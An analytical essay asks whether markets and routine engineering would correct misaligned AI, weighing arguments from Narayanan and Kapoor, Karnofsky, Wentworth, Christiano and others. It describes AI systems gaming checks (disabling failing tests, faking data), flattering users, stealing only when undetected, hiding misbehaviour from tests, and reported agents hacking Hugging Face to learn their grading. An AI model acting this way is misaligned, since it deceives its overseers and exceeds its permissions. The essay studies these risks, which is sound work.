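# Whether markets and ordinary engineering would correct misaligned AI

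## What is being asked, and how an AI product is corrected

Companies release artificial intelligence (AI) models with faults, as the makers of most products do. A chatbot may praise a bad business plan because its user seems attached to it. A coding assistant may report that a program works when it has only disabled the check that would have failed. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Many people therefore encounter a fault in a popular model soon after its release. Writers on AI disagree about whether selling a model to so many people exposes its faults and makes the company remove them.

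One side holds that a model that works against the wishes of its users or makers is a defective product, and that customers, engineers and courts will force its makers to fix it, as they do with bad brakes. Organisations also give important work only to systems that have behaved well on less important work, so a badly misbehaving system should fail long before anyone trusts it with much.

The other side holds that this pressure removes the faults people can see and have reason to pay to fix, but few others. A model can be useful, well liked and profitable while departing from what its makers intended in ways no customer notices, and those departures can persist and spread from one version to the next.

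A good deal of money and research effort depends on the answer. If markets and ordinary engineering correct misaligned AI, a company needs few people to look for misbehaviour that no customer has complained about, and governments need few rules requiring companies to look for it. Otherwise, someone has to look for that misbehaviour deliberately.

The answer also affects how much warning small failures can give of a catastrophic one. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel's view that, if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. Carlsmith agrees that early failures in weak systems would be valuable evidence, but he thinks it overoptimistic to rely on them. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's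 plan for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. They reject waiting for such a harm to happen before deciding how to prevent it.

### Misalignment, incompetence and misuse

Misalignment is a system's tendency to act against what its developer or user intended, not a lack of skill at the task. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use nearly the same definition in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they argue that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet.

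Carlsmith distinguishes misalignment from incompetence using the example of a system designed to make money on the stock market. If the system buys a share that then falls, it has pursued the right objective badly, like an employee who gives a poor presentation. A misaligned system is more like an employee who steals from the company, because it is competent at something its designer did not want. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to draw this line, and it can be hard to draw in practice. A chatbot may give a patient the same wrong drug dose because it learned the wrong number or because its training favoured confident answers over true ones.

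The two kinds of fault may call for different remedies. Shah and colleagues class it as a mistake if an AI system running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. They expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce mistakes drastically. They reserve "misalignment" for harm that a system causes "knowingly" against its developer's intent, but they define "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias that training has left in the model, even without any attempt to conceal it.

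In misuse, the model does what its user wants, as when a fraudster asks for a persuasive email and gets one. Fixing misalignment does not prevent this and may make it worse, since a system that reliably carries out people's intentions will carry out bad ones too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The dispute about markets and engineering is mainly about misalignment, where nobody intended the behaviour.

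### Faults that stay and faults that grow

People use "drift" to mean either that a fault persists, as when version four of a chatbot flatters its users just as much as version one did, or that a fault gets worse from version to version. Both count as drift here, provided they happen because nobody notices the departure from intended behaviour or nobody repairs it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a comic, harmless example of a fault that grows. After OpenAI launched its GPT-5.1 model in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in the answers of ChatGPT, its chatbot. The company did not find this especially alarming. A few months later GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and the word became more frequent again with GPT-5.5. Uses of a word are easier to count than many faults, but the habit still grew through several releases before the company found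 the cause.

### How developers build and update a model

People write the instructions in an ordinary program, but a language model consists mostly of "weights", numbers that set the strength of the connections in a large network. An automatic procedure adjusts these weights as the model processes examples. When the model misbehaves, there is usually no faulty line of code for an engineer to correct.

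Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous collection of text, images and other material through the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad information but no particular way of behaving. The developer then refines it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good sample answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces answers, a scoring process rates them, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

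Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that score highly with people or with a model of their preferences. For mathematics and programming, developers can score answers with an automated check, such as whether the code passes its tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT on a combination of signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and in line with its Model Spec, a published statement of how its models should behave. The relative weight of those signals affects how the model behaves.

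A developer makes a product by surrounding the model with other software, such as filters and a chat window. An agent is a system that carries out long tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. Because it acts as well as answers, its faults can do damage before anyone reads its output.

Before a release, OpenAI runs the new version against stored sets of questions. Experienced staff also talk to it and form an impression, which they call a "vibe check". The company runs safety tests too, but acknowledges that as of spring 2025 the ones that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, while tests for deception and invented facts were used more to track progress. For big launches, OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and risks. Finally, a small number of users try the new version, and the company compares their ratings and habits with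 those of people using the old one.

Tests of this kind are reliable only if a model behaves in the test as it will in use, which is now less safe to assume. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. This ability, called evaluation awareness, can make a model's behaviour in tests unrepresentative.

The cycle repeats after release. OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, each with new post-training. If something goes wrong, the company can change the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which takes hours, or restore the previous version, which took about a day in April 2025. Retraining takes longer. Users also rate responses with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI used those ratings as an additional reward signal in that April's update.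 A company can therefore use customer approval both as evidence about whether to release a model and as something it trains the model to obtain.

### Proxies, reward hacking and sycophancy

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. Diners use a restaurant's star rating as a proxy for good food, and a developer may use a thumbs-up as a proxy for a helpful answer. OpenAI describes its stored test questions as a proxy for how useful a model is.

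Reward hacking is scoring well on the training or test measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward, as when a pupil memorises a leaked answer key. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor mention a boat-racing program that learned to circle one spot and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. For example, a user describes a plan to leave a steady job for a doubtful business, and the chatbot calls the plan inspired. OpenAI reports that user feedback can favour the more agreeable answer, so training on that feedback can make a model more sycophantic. A model can please its users and still not behave as its developer intended. The small group of users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update seemed to like it, but the company's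 own Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, so the model was misaligned by the developer's stated intent.

### The correction loop

Software engineers have long experience of finding and fixing faults, and after a serious one they often write a "post-mortem" on what failed and why. Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote that OpenAI's account of its sycophantic update reminded him of a good post-mortem, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". Any repair needs five steps, and how closely fixing an AI resembles fixing other software depends on them. Suppose an update to a calendar app makes every appointment appear an hour late.

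1. The fault shows. Users miss meetings and complain the same morning.
2. Someone traces it to the system. Engineers compare the new version with the old one and find the line of code that handles summer time.
3. Someone has reason to act. Customers are cancelling their subscriptions, and a rival's calendar works.
4. The repair removes the cause. An engineer corrects the line and adds an automatic test that will catch the mistake if it ever returns.
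5. All this happens before serious harm. The corrected version goes out two days later, and the damage comes to some missed meetings.

The calendar had a visible fault, one that users or testers are likely to notice in ordinary use. If a fault is hidden, meaning they are unlikely to notice it, the loop may never start.

People can also notice a fault without knowing where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI will behave like earlier technologies, point out that it is fairly easy to trace a transport accident to a faulty product, but researchers still dispute which social harms to blame on social media feeds. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

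OpenAI was slow to correct its models' habit of mentioning goblins. The clue was an optional "Nerdy" personality that produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI then found that the reward signal for that personality tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers without them, in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The habit had spread to conversations that did not use the personality, and the training data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples of it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. The company therefore added an instruction to Codex, its programming product, that suppressed the habit without removing the tendency from the model. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the goblins.

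Different kinds of evidence are relevant to different steps. Economic theory and the history of earlier industries mostly help show whether anyone has a reason to act. Experiments that train models on customer approval test whether the pressure to please creates faults that customers miss, and experiments on retraining test whether a repair removes the cause of a fault or only hides it. Failures of chatbots in public use, and of agents in 2026, show how faults were discovered, who traced them, and how much harm happened first. Measurements across successive models show whether supposedly repaired faults returned.

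### Who drives the loop

Market feedback is pressure on a developer from customers, competitors, investors, insurers and the threat of lawsuits. Engineering feedback is the usual product cycle of testing, release, failure reports and repair. Dedicated safety work is research, testing and rules aimed at misalignment itself, whether or not a customer has complained. People who trust markets expect market and engineering feedback to be enough for most purposes.

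In a real company the three overlap, and it can be hard to say which of them led to a fix. Users' complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar led OpenAI to look into the model's verbal tics, but a safety researcher asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be added to the list of tics to check. OpenAI was already researching problems related to sycophancy, such as emotional reliance, before April 2025. None of that research was yet part of the release process, and the company began adding sycophancy tests to the process only after it had withdrawn the update.

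## The case that customers and engineers will correct misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that ordinary correction will work, and they start from how organisations adopt new technology. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay of 2025 they discuss the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment about an AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system seeks power because power helps it make paperclips, and in the end it uses up resources that people need to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody would have put such a system in charge of anything important. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

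1. Organisations let a system make consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably on less important ones.
2. A system that takes commands too literally, or lacks common sense, will fail at the less important ones.
3. Organisations shut down or redesign systems that fail.
4. So a system of this kind will not get the power to cause a catastrophe.

They give the example of a robot sent to the shop for paperclips "as quickly as possible". An over-literal robot might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

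Few people would dispute that last step, but organisations may not wait for proof before they trust a system, and minor tasks may not expose every dangerous one.

### Do organisations wait for proof?

Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim about caution with a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these still rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason, since it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every situation. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices, slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to stay under human control mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using.

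The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect very fast progress, thinks *AI as Normal Technology* covers only the most careful adopters. The group's response, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, contrasts a hospital buying specialised software, which takes long meetings and millions of dollars, with a doctor opening ChatGPT. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. That figure seems right to one member of the group, who is a doctor in the San Francisco area.

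The 76% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to look for mistakes in a treatment plan still chooses the treatment. But the adoption argument depends on an organisation deciding how far to trust a system, and nobody makes that decision when employees start using one on their own, often against company policy.

### A filter catches only what testers can see

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a tool that Epic, a hospital software company, sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when Epic validated it internally, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had relied on information that would not be available when a doctor needed the prediction.

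Epic's tool was incompetent rather than misaligned, and people did eventually find the problem. The case still shows that good results in an easier setting can be poor evidence about a harder one. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably use it to explain why hospitals adopt AI slowly, but it also counts against their confidence that bad systems will fail early.

Deceptive alignment is a harder case. The system appears aligned during testing and early use, then behaves harmfully once it has enough power. An adoption filter would let it through because the filter promotes whatever behaves well on small tasks.

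Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They argue that AI can help people detect deception as well as deceive them, and that developers can examine the inside of a model, an advantage the model does not have over them. They add that companies can put several defences around a system, so that it must get past all of them to do serious damage. For example, companies can give it access only to the files it needs, require a person to approve large payments, and make its actions reversible.

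People who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, reply that such a system would defeat all these checks and wait for an opportunity to act. The disagreement is largely about whether detection methods will improve as quickly as the systems they inspect, which can't be settled by describing how companies buy software.

Whoever is right, the argument no longer relies on customers at this point. Narayanan and Kapoor say that looking for deception is already a standard part of safety evaluations for powerful models, but this is dedicated safety work rather than market feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor also do not claim that markets are enough on their own. They want safety regulation to fill the gaps, and they acknowledge that consumers often cannot judge how safe a product is.

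### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject in September, after hundreds of OpenAI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them in a test. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they admit that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and evaluating a model, and that they had been "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity, while remaining weak in others.

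The admission about development and evaluation weakens the adoption argument most. A cautious buyer can refuse to trust a system with important work, but these agents attacked another company while they were still in testing, before any buyer could refuse them.

A company can have a good commercial reason to take precautions and still not take them. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that business sense would lead organisations to keep their AI under control. They later acknowledged that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident and that OpenAI had not adequately protected against it.

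Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm, and the agents were bad at hiding their traces. The public reacted fiercely to fairly small harms. In October, the Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) made a similar argument. It blamed the incidents on oversight and engineering flaws, and said companies could reduce these with monitoring and better "sandboxes", the sealed-off environments in which they test software.

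This is good news about the agents of 2026 but weaker evidence about later ones, because hiding one's traces is a skill, and developers are trying to make agents better at almost everything. Kapoor and Narayanan also credit the AI safety community with keeping up pressure on the companies, so the reaction did not come purely from customers objecting to a bad product.

They also now think additional money would do more good if companies spent it on "control" than on alignment. Control means limiting what a system can do, whatever its tendencies, through measures such as monitoring and restricted permissions. They do not consider control a solved problem, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. Control may well prevent harm, but it differs from correction because an agent that tries and fails to leave its sandbox still has the tendency to leave.

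### Customers and the values of AI

Another optimistic argument is that customers and regulators will influence the values of AI systems more than the personal morality of developers will. Several companies selling gradually better systems seem more likely than the scenario many people who worry about AI imagine, in which a single team builds the first system as capable as a human and gives it whatever values the team prefers. A company that ignores what its customers want will lose them to a competitor, and every company will have to obey the law. Customers and regulators have already influenced products such as GPT-4 in this way.

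This argument has some obvious limits. Training the best models costs so much that only a few companies can afford it, which leaves customers with few alternatives and less power. A government might also take over development. But these are familiar problems with markets, and the argument is still plausible.

A more important limit, which the argument's supporters state openly, is that it assumes someone has solved the technical problem of alignment. Car buyers get the colours they want because carmakers know how to paint cars. Customers can similarly influence which values a developer chooses for a model, but if the developer doesn't know how to give the model those values, the model may still behave in ways that neither the customers nor the developer wants.

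This argument leaves most of the dispute about misalignment unaddressed, because it covers only which intentions AI systems will serve, not whether they will reliably serve anyone's. Customer choice gives someone a reason to correct a misaligned system, but it does not supply a fix that removes the cause of the misalignment.

Optimists sometimes argue that alignment will be fairly easy. Current chatbots already give sensible moral answers to strange questions that are unlikely to have been in their training data. Judging work is also usually easier than doing it, so people could judge a system slightly more capable than themselves, train it to behave well, and use it to help judge the next one.

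But that chain works only if each helper is capable enough to spot bad behaviour and well-behaved enough to report it. OpenAI researchers tried something similar in 2023, using weaker models to train stronger ones in a series of small steps. The small steps helped with chess puzzles, but not with predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer. The result gives little reason to assume that the approach will work, though one experiment with older models does not show that it will fail.

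### Alignment as a selling point

Companies have made money from alignment research before. In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a family of models, to follow instructions. On the kinds of requests customers send, human raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to answers from a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's large general model. A company could please its customers more by training a model to do what they asked than by making it over 100 times larger.

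People understandably took this as a sign that safety and profit go together. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper written for governments, foundations and others who might support alignment work, describes that work as important both commercially and for safety. But researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had already used human preferences in 2017 to train agents on Atari games and simulated robot tasks, partly out of concern about safety, so commercial demand explains the method's spread better than its invention.

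People preferred InstructGPT's answers, but their preferences are only a proxy for alignment. On his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky accepts that training has made false, harmful and evasive answers much less common, as far as anyone can tell, and he reports that some people conclude that "the market takes care of it". He disagrees, because training can target only the behaviour that people can recognise as safe. If customers cannot tell a safe model from one that merely seems safe, they will pay the same for either.

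A more ambitious version of the argument relies on people other than customers and engineers who might stop a release. If many experts thought a new model had a 10% chance of destroying humanity, newspapers would report it, employees and directors would object, and governments would step in. The company might be unable to release the model until most experts accepted its solution to alignment. Even a company that cared only about beating its competitors should therefore invest heavily in alignment.

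People who make this argument point to the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2020 most of the public paid little attention, and a few weeks later much of the world was in lockdown. They admit that the response was often incompetent and that the response to dangerous AI might be too. In 2023 they also thought that companies were not on track to align systems more capable than humans. They claim that companies will have a strong reason to solve the problem, but not that they will necessarily solve it in time.

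Governments and newspapers also need to know that something is wrong. They can employ better testers than an ordinary customer can, so their involvement improves on relying on customers alone. But someone has to produce the 10% estimate in the example, and nobody will if a model hides its faults well enough. The commercial value of alignment could make matters worse in one respect, because a company with a better method might keep it secret while its competitors went on selling models without it.

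Events in the autumn of 2026 gave the argument some support. The Korea Times noted that OpenAI had withheld its latest model because of safety concerns, and Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* mentioned that Anthropic was delaying its next model to improve safety and security. Both companies were willing to put off sales even though they compete closely. The public had not used either model, so complaints from ordinary customers about those models cannot have been the reason. Fear of lawsuits, regulators or bad publicity may have contributed, and so may a sincere wish to avoid harm. A delay also gives a company time to fix a problem, but it does not show that the company has found a fix.

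### What economists know about agents

Economists have an extensive theory of how to get people to do what one wants. A "principal", such as a homeowner, hires an "agent", such as a builder, who knows more about the work and has different interests. The builder may charge £10,000 for a job he would have done for £8,000, because the homeowner cannot tell how much work it needs. Economists call the extra £2,000 an agency rent.

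The economist Robin Hanson has used principal-agent theory against Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who fears that people will gradually lose control to AI systems pursuing the wrong proxies. Hanson argues that if AI systems are agents, Christiano's forecast requires them to collect enormous agency rents, and that nothing in the theory suggests rents grow so large merely because agents are clever. People lose some money to the lawyers, surgeons and fund managers they hire, who know far more than they do, but they rarely lose everything.

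That usefully corrects the idea that a more intelligent agent must be a disastrous one. But the homeowner's losses stay small because she can get another quotation, refuse to pay, or take the builder to court, and because she has a fair idea of how builders cheat. Economists usually assume these conditions in their models. They say much less about agents that can do things the principal has never imagined, or that no court can restrain.

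Motivating an AI system with payment is also a problem. A builder wants money, so a homeowner can offer him some for finishing on time. An AI system's goals depend on its training, and developers cannot yet reliably choose them. The theory gives some reason to doubt that catastrophe would be automatic, but we cannot use it to estimate how large the losses would be if the usual conditions failed.

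### If AI improves faster than people can test it

All these arguments depend on buyers, regulators or competitors having time to react. The AI Futures Project thinks they may not. The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, producing models far more capable than anything Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

How quickly hospitals or courts adopt AI hardly matters in this scenario, because the most important customer for a new model is the company that made it. AI companies use their latest models in their own research and know how to use them well, and few regulations restrict this use. A model could help build a better one, which could in turn help build a better one still, before any outside organisation had finished testing the first.

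Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen suddenly. They expect AI's role in developers' work, which is already large, to keep growing gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that the increase will be continuous, but points out that a continuous increase can still be very steep. The two groups disagree about much else, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains why a middle ground between them is hard to find.

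Narayanan and Kapoor also replied in 2025 that the speed of progress inside a laboratory does not directly affect the danger, because risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. That reply is harder to defend now that they have admitted to neglecting risks from development and evaluation. A model in the laboratory can do harm outside it before anyone deploys the model, so the speed of progress there matters.

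The two groups partly agree about control. The AI Futures Project thinks control is valuable while AI is roughly as capable as a person, and might even work indefinitely if AI stayed that way. It doubts that control would work on a much more capable AI. It points out that intelligence agencies have excellent computer security but still have to worry about whether their employees are spies. The disagreement about markets and engineering therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI will improve. If progress is slow, people may catch many faults before they matter much, but if it is very fast, a fault may become dangerous between one test and the next.

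### Could small repairs lead to a larger failure?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI Safety* that repairs, which optimists treat as progress, might make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will improve her grip and let her climb higher but will not prevent the fall. Without the chalk she will break a few bones, but with it she may fall from high enough to die.

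Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. By this they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures increase how powerful we should expect AI to be when it first fails.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you should not do it.

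It follows that people should not provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but leads to a conclusion that seems absurd. They do not object to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not obviously become more dangerous over time.

The argument also applies to markets, though it was not originally about them. If companies keep removing the small faults that annoy customers, people will trust AI with more important work, and any remaining fault will do more damage when it appears.

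Much depends on the premise that a failure is certain. Suppose that AI becomes more powerful every year and that the chance of a first failure is 50% every year. On average, the failure comes in the second year. If safety measures reduce the chance to 10% every year, it comes on average in the tenth, when AI is much more powerful. But if the chance starts at 10% and then halves every year, there is about an 81% chance that the failure never comes.

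Cappelen and colleagues reply that the possible damage grows as well. If it doubles every year while the chance of failure halves, the expected damage hardly falls each year, and the cumulative total keeps growing. Safety therefore has to improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt that it can, because safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, because each further step towards perfection is harder than the last, and because even a brief period in which danger outpaced safety could be disastrous.

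These are good reasons to think safety is difficult, but they do not show that failure is certain. The paper does not measure how quickly safety or danger is growing. Damage, at least when measured in deaths, also cannot keep doubling forever.

Engineers can also learn from smaller faults before the first serious failure. Almost all the faults customers complain about kill far fewer than 10,000 people, so they do not count as failures in the argument. Cappelen and colleagues consider a related argument, that a serious first failure would at least teach people something. They reply that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. That holds only if a fall teaches the climber nothing useful for the next climb, which people who believe in learning from failure deny.

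A commenter in an online discussion of *AI Safety* objects instead that the paper overlooks proposals to pause or halt AI development. Unlike safety measures that help development continue, these proposals would stop it.

The argument is more convincing when a repair earns trust without removing the cause of the problem. Suppose a coding assistant disables tests that its programs would fail, and customers complain. The company retrains it, and it stops disabling tests, but only where programmers usually look. Its customers then let it work on more important programs with less supervision, where the remaining habit could do more harm. If the retraining had removed the habit, the customers would have been right to trust the assistant with more.

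## The case that feedback misses the faults that matter

People who doubt that markets will correct misaligned AI argue that each round of complaints and fixes deals only with what somebody noticed. They expect many repairs to produce something like a coding assistant that disables tests only where nobody looks, which would satisfy customers without removing the fault. They accept that companies will fix a great deal. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, even says that humanity probably survives if people can see the problems with AI and keep fixing them. He concludes that researchers should concentrate on cases where trial and error breaks down. That advice doesn't show that a breakdown is likely. To show that, he needs mechanisms that would cause one, and he and others have described several.

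### Paying for fewer error messages

Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays his developers a bonus whenever fewer error messages appear on his dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also discover that it is easier to make the program fail without reporting an error. The dashboard shows fewer errors while customers have as much trouble as before, and in time they have more, because nobody at the company sees new problems either.

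Wentworth thinks RLHF does the same thing to a model. Human raters consistently overlook some kinds of mistake, so training does not penalize them. Worse, a change that makes a noticeable mistake unnoticeable raises the score just as a real correction would. This can happen without the model being clever or planning anything. He accepts that RLHF fixes some problems in the short term, but calls it "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods because it makes the remaining problems harder to see.

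"Uniquely" seems too strong, since any company that retrains a model until it passes its tests runs the same risk. One of the failures Wentworth himself considers most likely is that a company sees a problem in advance, trains until it no longer sees the problem, and never deals with the cause. We would need experiments to find out how often retraining hides a fault and how often it removes one.

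One objection is that large organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, and we are still here. Wentworth agrees that they do, but replies that the problems often come out after a disaster, and that twentieth-century disasters were not big enough to kill everyone. This will persuade only readers who already think AI could do damage on that scale. For smaller harms the objection has some force, because societies do get by with organisations that hide things, though not without harm.

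### A hundred faults

An invented example shows how misleading a falling number of complaints can be. A new model has 100 faults, 80 visible and 20 hidden. In each round of release and repair, the company has a 50% chance of finding and fixing any given visible fault, but only a 2% chance for a hidden one. Each fault it finds produces one complaint.

The company can expect about 40 complaints in the first round. After five rounds, about 2.5 visible faults and 18.1 hidden ones remain, so 88% of the remaining faults are hidden. The company can expect fewer than two complaints in the sixth round, a fall of 96%, while the number of faults has fallen by 79%.

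Now suppose that one in ten repairs of a visible fault hides the fault, as the executive's bonus did. After five rounds the model has about 25 hidden faults, more than it started with, even though complaints have fallen by 96%.

Suppose instead that every repair works and the company also employs a team to look for hidden faults, which raises the chance of finding each one from 2% to 20% per round. Only about 6.6 hidden faults then remain.

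| After five rounds | Visible faults left | Hidden faults left | Fall in all faults | Fall in reports per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every repair works | 2.5 | 18.1 | 79% | 96% |
| One visible repair in ten hides the fault | 2.5 | 25.4 | 72% | 96% |
| Every repair works, and a team looks for hidden faults | 2.5 | 6.6 | 91% | 94% |

The company with the best model has the smallest drop in reported problems because its own team keeps finding more. A manager who judged the team by that figure might disband it.

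These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real proportions. The example also treats all faults as equally bad. If the hidden faults are as harmless as a fondness for goblins, the company in the first row has done very well. But the example does show that complaints can fall steeply with almost no progress on hidden faults, so the fall alone is poor evidence that a model is nearly free of them.

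### What nobody thinks to ask

Some faults stay hidden because nobody knows what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, a man asks a future AI system to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The design works, he shares it online, and soon everyone has clean power. The AI system would have told him if he had asked whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb, but it had no reason to mention it otherwise. Users have no reason to complain until someone discovers the danger.

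The generator works perfectly in every test its owner would think of running, so the tests give him no reason to ask about bombs. This can happen even though testing a product often draws attention to things its makers had not considered.

People who ask another AI system what they ought to be asking may be unable to judge its answer. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder, which looks to the lord like an odd ritual with manure. One adviser tells him that the powder will explode, and another that the ritual lets the enemy see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them, however long they argue. He could follow the recipe himself, but he would be mixing explosives in his own yard on the instructions of someone he has no reason to trust. He would also struggle to choose experts, because it takes expertise to tell a good one from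 a bad one.

A cautious lord might try a spoonful of the powder first, and much of engineering is finding a test small enough to be safe. Wentworth's example is most worrying where no such test exists.

A fault can also go unnoticed because its harm appears slowly. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm became clear only after decades of large-scale use. A chatbot that slightly worsened its users' judgement over ten years would do well in a two-week trial. Wentworth offers such slow harms as a possibility and does not claim that any particular one is likely.

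### Why a good test result may mean little

Carmakers crash test cars and learn roughly what would happen in a real accident. They try new models on quiet roads, where they will probably notice a faulty steering wheel, and if they miss something, the usual result is a few accidents and a recall. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, wishes AI safety research worked like this and gives four reasons it may not.

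The first reason is that a well-behaved system looks much like one that hides its misbehaviour well. If a company catches a model deceiving people, changes the training, and then catches it less often, the model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at lying or at judging when someone would catch it. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while he won the Tour de France seven times. Investigators established years later that he had doped.

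People also test AI while they are still in charge of it. King Lear asked his daughters how much they loved him before he gave away his kingdom, and he learned the truth afterwards. A deceptively aligned AI could mislead developers in the same way, by behaving well until they no longer control it. This concern has become more pressing since Karnofsky wrote, because models now recognize more often that they are being tested.

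His third reason has held up less well. In 2022 researchers had few models capable of deceiving their supervisors, so he compared their work to studying human medicine using only mice. He expected this to be temporary, and by 2026 researchers could study real agents that had broken into another company's systems. His last reason, that methods that work on roughly human-level systems may fail on far more capable ones, remains untested.

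Karnofsky returned to the subject in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), with a story about a company that takes reasonable care. Its AI systems that do research fake data to make new algorithms look better, and those told to make money do so by stealing. The company trains them to stop, and also trains against the same behaviour in simulated situations that might provoke it. Incidents become rare. Karnofsky fears that the systems now steal only when nobody will find out.

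An employee at an AI company has a chart on which incidents fall as the models become more powerful, and he expects a big enough model to have none. A colleague replies that models that were getting better at avoiding detection would produce the same chart. She is right, so the chart can't show whether the models are misbehaving less or hiding it better. They would need evidence from another source, such as a reliable way of examining what happens inside the model. She asks for more work on that, but he tells her it is speculative and that a competitor would get ahead in the meantime.

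Nobody in the story is lazy or indifferent to safety. The company spends real money on repairs, but only for the faults it can see. Karnofsky calls his argument far from watertight and thinks that ordinary training might work as intended, especially if developers make few mistakes in their feedback.

### Getting what we measure

A fault can also persist when nothing hides it, if the people in charge measure the wrong thing. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) gives the example of persuading a man called Bob to vote for Alice. We can try different messages, see which work, and improve quickly. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether a vote for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because we can't quickly see whether we have succeeded.

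Trial and error already favours goals that people can measure quickly and easily. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these goals and ones that are harder to measure, because it can try far more strategies than people can. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime might prevent some crimes at first, and later find that discouraging victims from reporting crimes lowers the figure more.

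People can notice this and choose a better measure, perhaps by surveying victims. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. But as AI systems take over more of the economy and government, he thinks choosing the repairs will become too complicated for unaided human reasoning, so people will use trial and error for that too and judge each repair by some other easily measured result. The survey results might improve because the police have learned to make people feel safe. Christiano doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for some time.

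The essay describes a way things could fail, but Christiano says in the comments that he expected people to avoid catastrophe in the median case.

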